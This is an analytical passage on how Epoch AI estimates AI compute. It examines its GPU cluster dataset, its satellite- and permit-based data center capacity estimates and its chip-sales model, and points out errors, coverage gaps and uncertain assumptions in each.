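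People checked every candidate cluster by hand and looked for its owner, location, chips and starting date, using the AI search service Perplexity to find more sources. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. An Epoch AI employee then rechecked more than 500 important entries.

A cluster's starting date is often the date of the first report that it exists, which the researchers expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. For example, the dataset lists Colossus 1 as reaching 200,000 chips on February 18, 2025, although some evidence suggests it did so by early December 2024. If the delay were the same for every cluster, it would not change the growth rates calculated from the data.

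### Upgrades, duplicates and doubtful entries

Large clusters often grow in stages. Epoch AI creates a new entry for an upgrade if it raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips (*GPU Clusters Documentation*, 2025). Colossus 1 has one entry for its first 100,000 GPUs and another for all 200,000. Pilz and colleagues drop the older entry from their totals once the newer one starts, because counting both would put Colossus 1 at 300,000 GPUs.

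Duplicates are harder to spot because companies may announce the same cluster under different names. The researchers flag an entry if they think there is more than a 25% chance that it duplicates another. One flagged entry is a rumored cluster of 100,000 GB200s in the Middle East, which they suspect is a machine that Microsoft was to run for the Emirati company G42.

Each entry also has a grade of "confirmed", "likely" or "unlikely" for whether the cluster exists in roughly the form described. The main analysis excludes "unlikely" entries, planned systems, possible duplicates and systems that may span several sites. These filters reduce 825 raw entries to 470, of which 389 started operating in 2019 or later.

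Epoch AI uses the grade "likely" generously. In its 2025 data, it applies the grade to an "existing" cluster of 100,000 H100s at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, while noting that the evidence is almost all inference and rumor. The count combines SemiAnalysis' estimate of the GPUs in one building with satellite images of five finished buildings. Epoch AI also labels an Oracle cluster of 65,536 H200s "existing" and "likely", although it notes that Oracle may only have been advertising the largest size it could build. Both clusters ranked among the world's top ten when they supposedly opened, so they count toward the growth rates below.

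The grade is even less informative for planned systems. Five European "AI gigafactories" are each listed as "likely" with 40,000 GB200s, although the European Union was still inviting proposals for them at the time.

Readers can't check the Chinese entries because the public file omits their names and sources. It also rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster listed with 100,000 chips may have anywhere from 95,000 to 150,000. Every system in mainland China has the same map coordinates. Epoch AI obscures these details to protect its sources, because Chinese owners had reportedly become less open after American think tanks drew attention to their disclosures. Some Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports had disappeared or been replaced with malware. The paper's calculations use the original figures, which Epoch AI may share with researchers it trusts.

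### The formulas for performance, power and cost

Performance is the simplest calculation:

Performance = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip, without sparsity

Pilz and colleagues calculate their trends from 16-bit speed because 92% of the systems they analyze have a 16-bit figure and not all developers had moved to 8-bit training. Elsewhere, they convert performance to H100 equivalents using the lowest precision a system's chips support, which lowers the count for some old machines. Summit, a US government supercomputer whose V100 chips lack fast 8-bit arithmetic, counts as 3,492 H100s when both chips run at 16 bits, but as about half that if its 16-bit speed is divided by the H100's 8-bit speed.

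About 15% of the systems have a power figure from their owner. For the others, the researchers estimate the peak draw of the whole site:

Power = number of chips × TDP × system overhead × PUE

The system overhead stands for the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, switches and storage. Epoch AI's documentation sets it at 1.82, based on Nvidia's specifications for an H100 server. The PUE comes from an American government-commissioned report that put specialized AI data centers at 1.14 in 2023, and the researchers assume that it falls slightly each year. For Colossus 1, the formula with the 2023 ratio gives:

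200,000 × 700 watts × 1.82 × 1.14 = 290 megawatts

This matches the paper's rounded figure of 300 megawatts, but partly by luck, because Epoch AI has used several sets of factors.

| Factors used for Colossus 1 | Overhead | PUE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper | 2.03 | 1.10 | 313 MW |
| Documentation, with the 2023 PUE | 1.82 | 1.14 | 290 MW |
| Entry in the dataset | 1.82 | 1.10 | 280 MW |
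| Epoch AI's later figures (section 1) | 2.08 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 349 to 407 MW |

An overhead of 1.82 covers only the server. Epoch AI's later method also counts equipment outside the server, such as network switches, and gives the same 290 megawatts for Colossus 1, but for IT power alone, excluding cooling. The older method also uses an annual average PUE instead of the peak PUE needed. For both reasons, it probably underestimates peak facility power.

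The dataset has a reported figure of 150 megawatts for the first 100,000 GPUs in Colossus 1. The older formula gives 143 megawatts and the later one at least 174. This limited direct evidence doesn't show which formula is more accurate, because owners' figures may refer to either IT power or facility power.

Pilz and colleagues compared their estimates with reported power wherever they had both, and found a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the formula ranks systems well and scales correctly with size. But it is little evidence that the overhead factor is right, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were 25% too low.

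Hardware cost follows the same pattern:

Cost = number of chips × price per chip × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 converts the price of a chip into the price of a complete server, and is roughly the average for three older Nvidia GPUs. The factor of 1.23 adds the cost of the network between servers, and 0.85 applies a 15% discount for large buyers. Together they multiply the chip price by 1.71. The dataset's estimate for Colossus 1 is $7.1 billion, which implies a price of about $21,000 per GPU. The estimate excludes the building, electricity and maintenance.

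These prices are much less certain than the chip counts. Buyers negotiate prices privately, and Google didn't sell TPUs at the time, so the researchers guessed a TPU's price from comparable Nvidia chips. Their cost estimates have a 90% interval of about a factor of three in either direction. For Colossus 1, the interval is about $2.4 billion to $21 billion.

### How fast the largest clusters grew

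Pilz and colleagues took the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit performance when they started operating, between January 2019 and March 2025, and fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each measure. As a simpler check, the last column of the table below shows the yearly growth from Summit, the leader in January 2019, to Colossus 1, the leader in March 2025.

| Measure | Growth per year, 57 systems | 90% interval | Growth per year, Summit to Colossus 1 |
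|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74× | 1.93× |
| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78× | 1.38× |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.49–1.71× | 1.40× |
| Power | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15× | 1.66× |
| Hardware cost | 1.92× | 1.76–2.11× | 1.78× |

Performance grew 2.54 times a year, doubling about every nine months. More chips and better chips contributed equally to this growth. Power and cost grew more slowly than performance because newer chips do more computing per watt and per dollar.

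A footnote in the first version of the paper gives Summit's 16-bit performance as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. Summit has 27,648 V100s, each rated at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a total of 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a table elsewhere in the paper gives this figure. The paper's statement that Colossus 1 has over 50 times Summit's performance is still correct, since the ratio is 57.

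Even with the correct figure, performance grew only 1.93 times a year between the two leaders, well below the interval for the 57 systems. The difference comes from the choice of starting point. Summit opened in 2018 and was still the largest known system in mid-2020, so the machines that entered the top ten in 2019 and 2020 were smaller. The regression starts with those smaller machines and excludes Summit and several other large systems from 2017 and 2018 that lie well above the trend. Pilz and colleagues searched those years less thoroughly and say that including them would probably lower the growth in chip numbers.

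The higher rate still describes the AI industry better. Summit and similar systems were government machines for scientific research, and companies didn't build on that scale until later. The largest company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.69 a year (interval 2.47–2.92), compared with 1.9 (1.6–2.2) for those owned by governments and universities.

### What the dataset covers

The dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2025. The researchers got this range by comparing the dataset with outside estimates of chip production, companies' purchases and total capacity in China. Coverage varied much more widely for individual chips and companies.

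| Group | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 12% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips made for China | about 2% |
| Meta | 43% |
| Microsoft | 20% |
| AWS | 10% |
| Google's H100s | 5% |
| Apple | 0% |

Some of these percentages are less reliable than they look. The paper's summary and Epoch AI's documentation list AWS at 10%, but the paper's detailed table lists it at 0%. AWS had announced clusters of 20,000 H100s without saying whether each was on a single campus, so the researchers didn't count them.

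The H100 range also has a small arithmetic problem. The dataset contains 830,000 H100s and H200s. The paper estimates that Nvidia had made 2.5 to 4.5 million, which would mean coverage of 18–33%. Nvidia's later count of 4 million Hopper GPUs (section 2) rules out the upper estimate, so coverage must have been at least 21%.

The dataset's coverage varies across companies with their reasons to publicize hardware. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to advertise successful installations, while Google used its TPUs in its own data centers and gained little by describing them. In China, the dataset includes 3% of the Hopper GPUs that ByteDance reportedly bought and none of Tencent's. It covers more of China's total computing performance, 10–20% of the amount estimated by the market research firm IDC, partly because many Chinese announcements state a cluster's speed without naming its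 chips.

Pilz and colleagues also checked whether their dataset included the clusters used for the 25 largest known training runs. They found a plausible match for 12. Three of these matches are guesses based on a similar description. Another three clusters are in the dataset only because the developers described them when publishing their models, so these matches don't show that the search would have found the clusters otherwise.

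That leaves six training runs matched to clusters that the researchers found independently. Three of the six are versions of Meta's Llama, trained on the same pair of clusters. The others are xAI's Grok-3, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mistral Large. The dataset has no match for any of the three Anthropic models on the list, or for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Whether the sample is representative

The dataset's coverage is too uneven to represent the distribution of computing performance across chips or companies, although Epoch AI believes the overall distribution "remains broadly representative". Among systems whose chips are known, Nvidia chips account for 86% of the performance and Google chips for 2%, and the dataset includes fewer than 1 in 25 of Google's TPUs. A ranking of companies based on the dataset would put Meta far too high. Pilz and colleagues recognize the problem and decline to analyze the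 distribution across chips or companies.

Epoch AI reports that private companies' share of the recorded performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, an increase it considers large and robust. It calculated a 90% interval of 69–87% for the 2025 share by repeatedly drawing random samples from the clusters in the dataset. This method shows how much the share depends on which of the known clusters are included. It can't correct for companies hiding more of their clusters than governments do, which Epoch AI acknowledges makes the public share look larger than it is.

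If the dataset contained 12% of private capacity and 60% of all other capacity, its overall coverage would be 14%, in the middle of the researchers' range, but the true private share in 2025 would be 95%, well outside the interval. If coverage had been equally uneven in 2019, the true private share then would have been 77% instead of 40%. Companies' share would still have risen, but by 18 percentage points, less than half the recorded rise. Pilz and colleagues suggest that secrecy might make their data understate the shift. For that to be true in percentage points, companies would need to have become considerably more secretive over the period.

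The country shares, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, also depend on who publishes information about their clusters. A single machine can change them, since Colossus 1 makes up more than a fifth of the American total. The American lead also depends on the unit. By the paper's totals, the United States has 7.7 times China's capacity in H100e but only 4.8 times in 16-bit FLOP/s.

Growth rates for the largest clusters are less sensitive to gaps, because a regression that uses only the top ten is unaffected by thousands of missing small clusters. It is affected when clusters that belong in the top ten are missing, and several probably are. The dataset lists at least seven Google campuses without chip counts and classes them all as planned, although its source for the one in New Albany, Ohio, reports that the site was already running three generations of TPU. None of these campuses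 could enter the top ten, because they have no performance figure.

If the leading clusters missing from the data were larger than the known ones by the same factor in 2019 and 2025, the estimated size of the top clusters would be too low but their growth rate would be right. The rate would be wrong only if disclosure changed. True growth would have been faster than 2.54 times a year if companies became more secretive as their clusters grew, and slower if they hid more in the early years, when the press paid less attention to GPU clusters. The published intervals don't account for either possibility. The constant factors in the power and cost formulas are less of a concern, because an error of the same proportion every year cancels out of a growth rate.

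The dataset is now useful mainly for this earlier period. By late August 2026, Epoch AI had marked it as deprecated and was directing readers to its AI Data Centers database. In the 2025 rows, Colossus 1 is the largest cluster in operation, and Colossus 2 and Amazon's Indiana campus are still listed as planned.

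## Estimating a data center's capacity from satellite images and permits

GPU Clusters had no chip counts for several of Google's campuses because no public source gave any. Satellite images can partly fill that gap. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building limits how much power the chips inside can draw.

Epoch AI built its AI Data Centers database on this idea. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database under an earlier name on November 4, 2025, with 13 sites, all in the United States. A year later, Epoch AI listed 96 sites in several countries, with a total capacity of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

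### Finding a site and recognizing it

Epoch AI's researchers find most sites through company announcements, news stories and other databases, according to its *Methodology*. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, was already in the GPU Clusters database. Other sites take some searching. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

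From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for three kinds of equipment that together distinguish it. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, and they sit on the roof or around the building. Backup generators are boxes in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid, usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it.

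The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds ways to avoid misreading the images. Generators have no fans, which distinguishes them from cooling units. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. A substation beside a data center may serve other customers, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, substations may be indoors. According to the guide, analysts probably could not find data centers from images alone. Epoch AI's search in Mississippi is consistent with this, since the researchers already knew which county to search.

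Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 have pixels ten meters wide, small enough to show when a company clears land or puts a roof on a building. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels 30 centimeters wide or smaller. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

### Telling when a building is in use

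A building can look finished for months before its chips are running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the evidence used to date each of the site's eight buildings. On September 26, 2025, satellite images showed neatly parked cars around Building 1, but trucks and construction equipment around Building 2. Four days later, Crusoe, the developer, announced that the first phase was live. Epoch AI therefore dates Building 1 to late September. It takes Building 2's date, December 24, from a regulatory filing.

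Buildings 3 and 4 in Abilene looked complete on March 24, 2026. But Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 megawatts were operational there, which is only two buildings' worth, so Epoch AI dated the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23.

Satellite images sometimes show directly that a data center is operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites colored smears over some of the cooling fans at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves a colored trace. Water vapor above a cooling tower also shows that the cooling is on, but neither sign reveals how many chips are running.

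The evidence for the opening date of Abilene's Buildings 7 and 8 is much weaker. Epoch AI counts them as operational from November 1, 2026. It chose that date because Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and it had estimated that Building 3 opened seven months later. Epoch AI now dates Building 3's opening to May 23, which makes the gap eight months, so the same reasoning would put the opening of Buildings 7 and 8 in late November. The two buildings make up a quarter of the site's listed capacity of 824 megawatts and 1.02 million H100e.

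### What permits and company statements add

Abilene's air quality permits cover 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. Permits often list each generator's capacity, so analysts can add up a site's backup power.

Estimating the site's own power from that total requires assuming how many generators are spare. marksblogg's *American Data Centers* reproduces a permit dataset's record for a site in Maricopa County, Arizona. The record's figures imply about 186 megawatts of generator capacity. Its estimates of the site's power range from 47 megawatts, assuming a full duplicate set of generators, to 112 megawatts, assuming the site draws 60% of the generators' capacity.

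A common rule of thumb is that data centers generally use at least 60% of their backup power capacity. Insider attributes it to Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, and used it to estimate that Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia would need at least 2.7 gigawatts. Amazon called the estimate inaccurate but didn't offer a better one. According to Epoch AI, some sites, increasingly the largest ones, have much less backup power than their peak demand, so the rule can also underestimate how much power a site needs.

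Permits can provide details that images can't show. The application for Abilene's first two buildings includes blueprints, and a draft permit for Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, describes the cooling towers. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, uses air permits to find the models and capacities of gas turbines.

But builders don't always keep to their permits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI got permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. xAI later removed the extra turbines and got a permit for 15 permanent ones, and an image from October 2025 shows 12.

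Companies can announce construction milestones before they reach them. On April 21, 2025, the data center company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from April 3, cited in the Federation of American Scientists' guide, shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the guide, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

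### From cooling units to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity, or how much heat it can remove, from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. It collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and used regression to find how capacity depends on these features. It has separate formulas for air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant, and cooling towers, which evaporate water.

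The researchers then convert cooling capacity into power:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI uses the peak PUE ratios in section 1, normally 1.2 or 1.4.

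One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. The draft permit gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 212 megawatts

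The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit lists a water flow, not an amount of heat. The heat also depends on how much the water cools in the tower, and the convention implies a drop of about 10°F (5.6°C). At 8°F, the same flow would carry only 169 megawatts.

The match also tests only the first step of the calculation. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by a cooling overhead of between 1 and 1.2 would give the building at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts for each building and does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, but they would have to account for more than half of the cooling capacity. If another building were equipped like Omaha's, an analyst who estimated its IT power from its cooling towers alone would overestimate it by a factor of at least 2.2.

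### Six estimates for one building

The researchers had six sources for the facility power of each building in Abilene. Some were direct reports, and others were calculations from the cooling equipment or the chips. The results ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

When they know how many chips a building holds, they can calculate its power without the cooling model:

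IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI trusts estimates based on chip counts more than the cooling model, but it can seldom make them because companies rarely disclose how many chips they have. At Abilene, it assumes that Building 1 holds about 50,000 GB200 GPUs. At 48,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts (see section 1), they need 104 megawatts of IT power. Multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 146 megawatts of facility power, almost exactly the figure Epoch AI chose.

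In September 2026, Oracle told investors that the six buildings it had delivered represented 618 megawatts, or 103 each. This matches the IT power per building that Crusoe had reported earlier, and at the same PUE it implies 144 megawatts of facility power per building. The highest of the six estimates, 190 megawatts, was about 32% above that. In October, Epoch AI reduced its total for the finished site from 843 to 824 megawatts of IT power, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

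Oracle's figure shows that the researchers chose well among their sources. It is weaker evidence for the cooling model, because the researchers were also guided by the companies' own figures.

### How accurate the power estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's actual capacity can be between half and twice the model's prediction, depending on its operating conditions. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and they were between 77% and 118% of that value.

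These results may overstate the model's accuracy on new sites, because the researchers tuned it partly on the same reference data. Its largest error was bigger before the tuning. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so matching them does not prove the model is right. A stronger test would be to publish predictions for new sites and compare them with figures that companies disclose later.

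Epoch AI's more cautious figure is that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means a range of 71 to 140 megawatts, with a one-in-five chance that the actual value is outside it. If errors at different sites were independent, they would mostly cancel out, and the total for 96 sites would be accurate to within several percent. But a wrong assumption about cooling overhead or spare capacity would bias the estimates for many sites in the same direction.

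Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower formula to the site and got 1.5 gigawatts. It considered that unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the equipment was air-cooled. The fans cool water in a closed loop without evaporating it, which removes far less heat per fan than evaporative cooling does.

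Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 megawatts of IT power for the first building, or about 440 megawatts of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. That is close to the 450 megawatts that Lockwood, whose website documents large computing systems, gives. The original result was therefore three to four times too high, depending on whether it represented facility or IT power. If all 172 fans serve the first building, each handles 2.1 to 2.6 megawatts, compared with 15 megawatts for each of the slightly smaller fans in Omaha.

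Fairwater's capacity has been difficult to estimate. In *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI projected 3.3 gigawatts for four buildings, or around a gigawatt each, but warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. It now expects less than half a gigawatt from each of the first two buildings. Microsoft has since changed its plan to 11 buildings, so the old and new site totals are not comparable.

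The current Fairwater estimate uses satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip data, but not the cooling model. For a sister site near Atlanta, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* still uses the cooling model, along with drone images, which can be taken from close enough to show the type of cooling equipment.

Standard AWS buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them, so estimates of their capacity have to rely on permits, company statements and chip counts. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

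### From megawatts to chips

With an estimate of IT power, the researchers can calculate how many chips a site could run:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (TDP × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other equipment in each server, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the servers. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines the two into a factor of 1.74, which it takes from Nvidia's GB200 rack. It then converts the chip count to H100e with the formula in section 1.

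Both calculations depend on the type of chip, which many companies don't disclose. In those cases, Epoch AI uses its own sales and ownership data and assumes that a building contains the chips its owner was acquiring one quarter earlier. For example, it assumes that a Google data center that opened in early 2026 has a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7, and that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 has Nvidia's B200. The database labels each chip type and quantity as a company disclosure or an estimate, according to Epoch AI's *Records*.

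The Omaha campus shows how much the guess about chips matters. Epoch AI assigns every building there the same IT power but assumes the later ones have newer chips.

| Google building in Omaha | Status in September 2026 | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operational | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | Operational | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | Operational (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
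| 4 | Projected | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | Projected | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

Building 3 has 2.3 times the computing capacity of Building 2 at the same power. Guessing the wrong chip generation can therefore cause a larger error than the factor-of-1.4 error that Epoch AI gives for power.

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had previously assumed that all the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C. The new estimate includes two other Huawei models and about 84,000 of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market.

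Images occasionally give a clue about which chips a data center uses. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers. The researchers inferred that they hold the same number of servers, each using slightly more power, which would be consistent with Nvidia's B300. Whether the chips are B200s or B300s doesn't affect the total, because both count equally in H100e.

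A building may also have empty racks. For its estimates of Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone.

The method could become circular, because Epoch AI's ownership figures for xAI, and partly those for Amazon, come from its analyses of their data centers. To avoid this, the method uses only ownership data that doesn't depend on the site estimates.

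### Estimating what a site cost

The last formula converts power into money:

Capital cost = gigawatts of IT power × $38 billion

The capital needed to get Abilene's 824 megawatts running is estimated at about $31 billion. The estimate doesn't show when the owner pays, since an owner that borrows may repay the money years later.

When Epoch AI launched the database, it put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. IT power is 1.14 times server power, so this equals $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The published number later fell by $6 billion, but the underlying cost estimate barely changed.

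Epoch AI uses the same cost per gigawatt for every site because the price of AI chips per watt has stayed nearly flat over time. It therefore estimates that each 79-megawatt building in Omaha costs $3 billion, whichever generation of TPU it contains. But the price per watt can vary between companies. Google gets TPUs at its suppliers' prices, while most owners of Nvidia GPUs also pay Nvidia's profit margin, so the estimate may overstate what Google spent.

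### Public guides and private models

Epoch AI publishes its formulas but says little about how to interpret the images, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. The Federation's guide covers interpretation in detail, but it is not an independent check on the method because its author previously helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database.

The guide is more cautious about measuring capacity. It recommends satellite images mainly for following construction and treats power estimates as approximations. For Colossus 1, it reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published 300 megawatts but is too wide to confirm it. The guide also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that analysts could hardly determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from images. Epoch AI's later work suggests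 that they were too pessimistic about power. Their doubts about chip type hold up better, since Epoch AI identifies chips mostly from sales data and company disclosures.

SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images in its own model of data centers. It sells the model to companies for forecasting and business intelligence, so the public can't inspect the full data. Epoch AI's data are free to download and reuse, according to its *AI data centers* (2026), and each site has a spreadsheet of calculations. An outsider can therefore recount the fans in an image and challenge Epoch AI's estimate, but can't do this for most of SemiAnalysis's estimates.

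SemiAnalysis has published a few estimates, but they are hard to compare with Epoch AI's. *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter article by Data Center Richness, reports that SemiAnalysis puts Google's capacity around Columbus, Ohio, at more than a gigawatt, of which about 500 megawatts are for AI. SemiAnalysis includes ordinary cloud computing and combines several campuses in a region. Its Omaha total includes campuses across the state line in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Epoch AI counts only AI hardware, and its rule of thumb is that buildings on one site should be less than 10 kilometers apart. The two firms' figures for Google in Omaha could therefore be very different even if they agreed about every building.

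### How much of the world the database covers

At its launch, the database covered about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, or about 15% by Epoch AI's figure. TechSpot mistakenly reported the 15% as the share of computing capacity that remained hidden. By September 16, 2026, coverage had risen to 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI put coverage at 46% on December 3, with a 90% interval of 30–79%.

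The interval is wide because both parts of the fraction are estimates. The sites' capacity depends on the assumptions about power and chips described above, and the world total comes from Epoch AI's sales database. If coverage is 30%, there is more than twice as much capacity outside these sites as in them, but if it is 79%, there is only about a quarter as much.

Most of the sites opened in 2024 or later, because Epoch AI generally excludes older ones to focus on buildings designed for AI. Adding up the sites' timelines therefore understates the industry's early capacity and overstates how fast it grew. Sites under 100 megawatts are also easy to miss, and Epoch AI acknowledges that together they could hold a significant amount of compute.

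Coverage outside the United States is thinner, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites there to make the database more balanced. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the data, notes that only 3 of the 86 sites listed at the time were in China. Epoch AI has since added more Chinese sites, but the number it can identify from public evidence does not reliably indicate China's share of world capacity.

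## Estimating the world total from chip sales

Epoch AI's coverage figures for its data center database depend on an estimate of all the AI chips in the world, including those in buildings that nobody has identified. That estimate usually starts with the chipmakers. They seldom publish how many chips they sell, but dividing their reported revenue by an average price gives an approximate number. Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database does this for Nvidia and AMD, and combines other evidence for Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon.

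### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The calculation for each Nvidia product is:

Chips sold = hardware revenue × product's share of that revenue ÷ average price per chip

Every quarter, Nvidia reports its data center revenue, split into networking and "compute". Compute includes GPUs, the processors sold with them, and a little software and cloud computing. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI infers the split from Nvidia's comments to investors. For example, Nvidia said Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of data center compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025.

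Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, shows how the method works. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion, or about $99 billion without software and cloud. H20 sales to China accounted for about 13%, and the first Blackwells brought in $11 billion. That leaves about $75 billion for the H100 and H200. Epoch AI assumes that these cost between $25,000 and $32,000 each in 2024, with a midpoint of $28,200:

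$75 billion ÷ $32,000 = 2.3 million GPUs

$75 billion ÷ $28,200 = 2.7 million GPUs

$75 billion ÷ $25,000 = 3.0 million GPUs

The range is the same in H100e. Epoch AI's full model also gives about 2.7 million for 2024. It repeats the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and takes its 90% interval from the spread of results. Most of the database's intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate.

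Prices are the least reliable input. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally estimated the H100's price at $25,000 to $40,000, but six months later the Financial Times quoted a SemiAnalysis figure of $20,000 to $23,000. Some of these prices are for the GPU alone, and others include a share of the server's price. By one estimate, a complete server with eight H100s sold for 38% more than the GPUs in it. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them, so Nvidia's revenue per GPU falls between the price of a GPU alone and the price per GPU of a complete server.

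### The check against Nvidia's own count

Nvidia's shipment figures (section 2) come from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who presented them in late 2025. His slide listed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because it counted each die separately. A Blackwell GPU has two dies, so the usual count is 3 million.

| Shipments through October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
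| Hopper GPUs | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because Epoch AI acknowledges that it raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Huang also said that Hopper had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, while Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion. At SemiAnalysis' average 2024 price of $24,000, that would buy 5.25 million GPUs, 31% more than Nvidia disclosed. The model gets a lower count because it assumes higher prices.

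Epoch AI's changelog describes one of these adjustments. In January 2026, the researchers found that their code was using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they had intended, which lowered the estimated number of chips. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper total above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed. They then raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had been before the fix.

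Using a company's own count to narrow down uncertain prices is reasonable and probably made the database more accurate. But the Hopper disclosure is now an input to the model, so the close match isn't evidence of how well the method works without such a disclosure. The match also doesn't test the figures for individual years, because Huang gave only a cumulative total.

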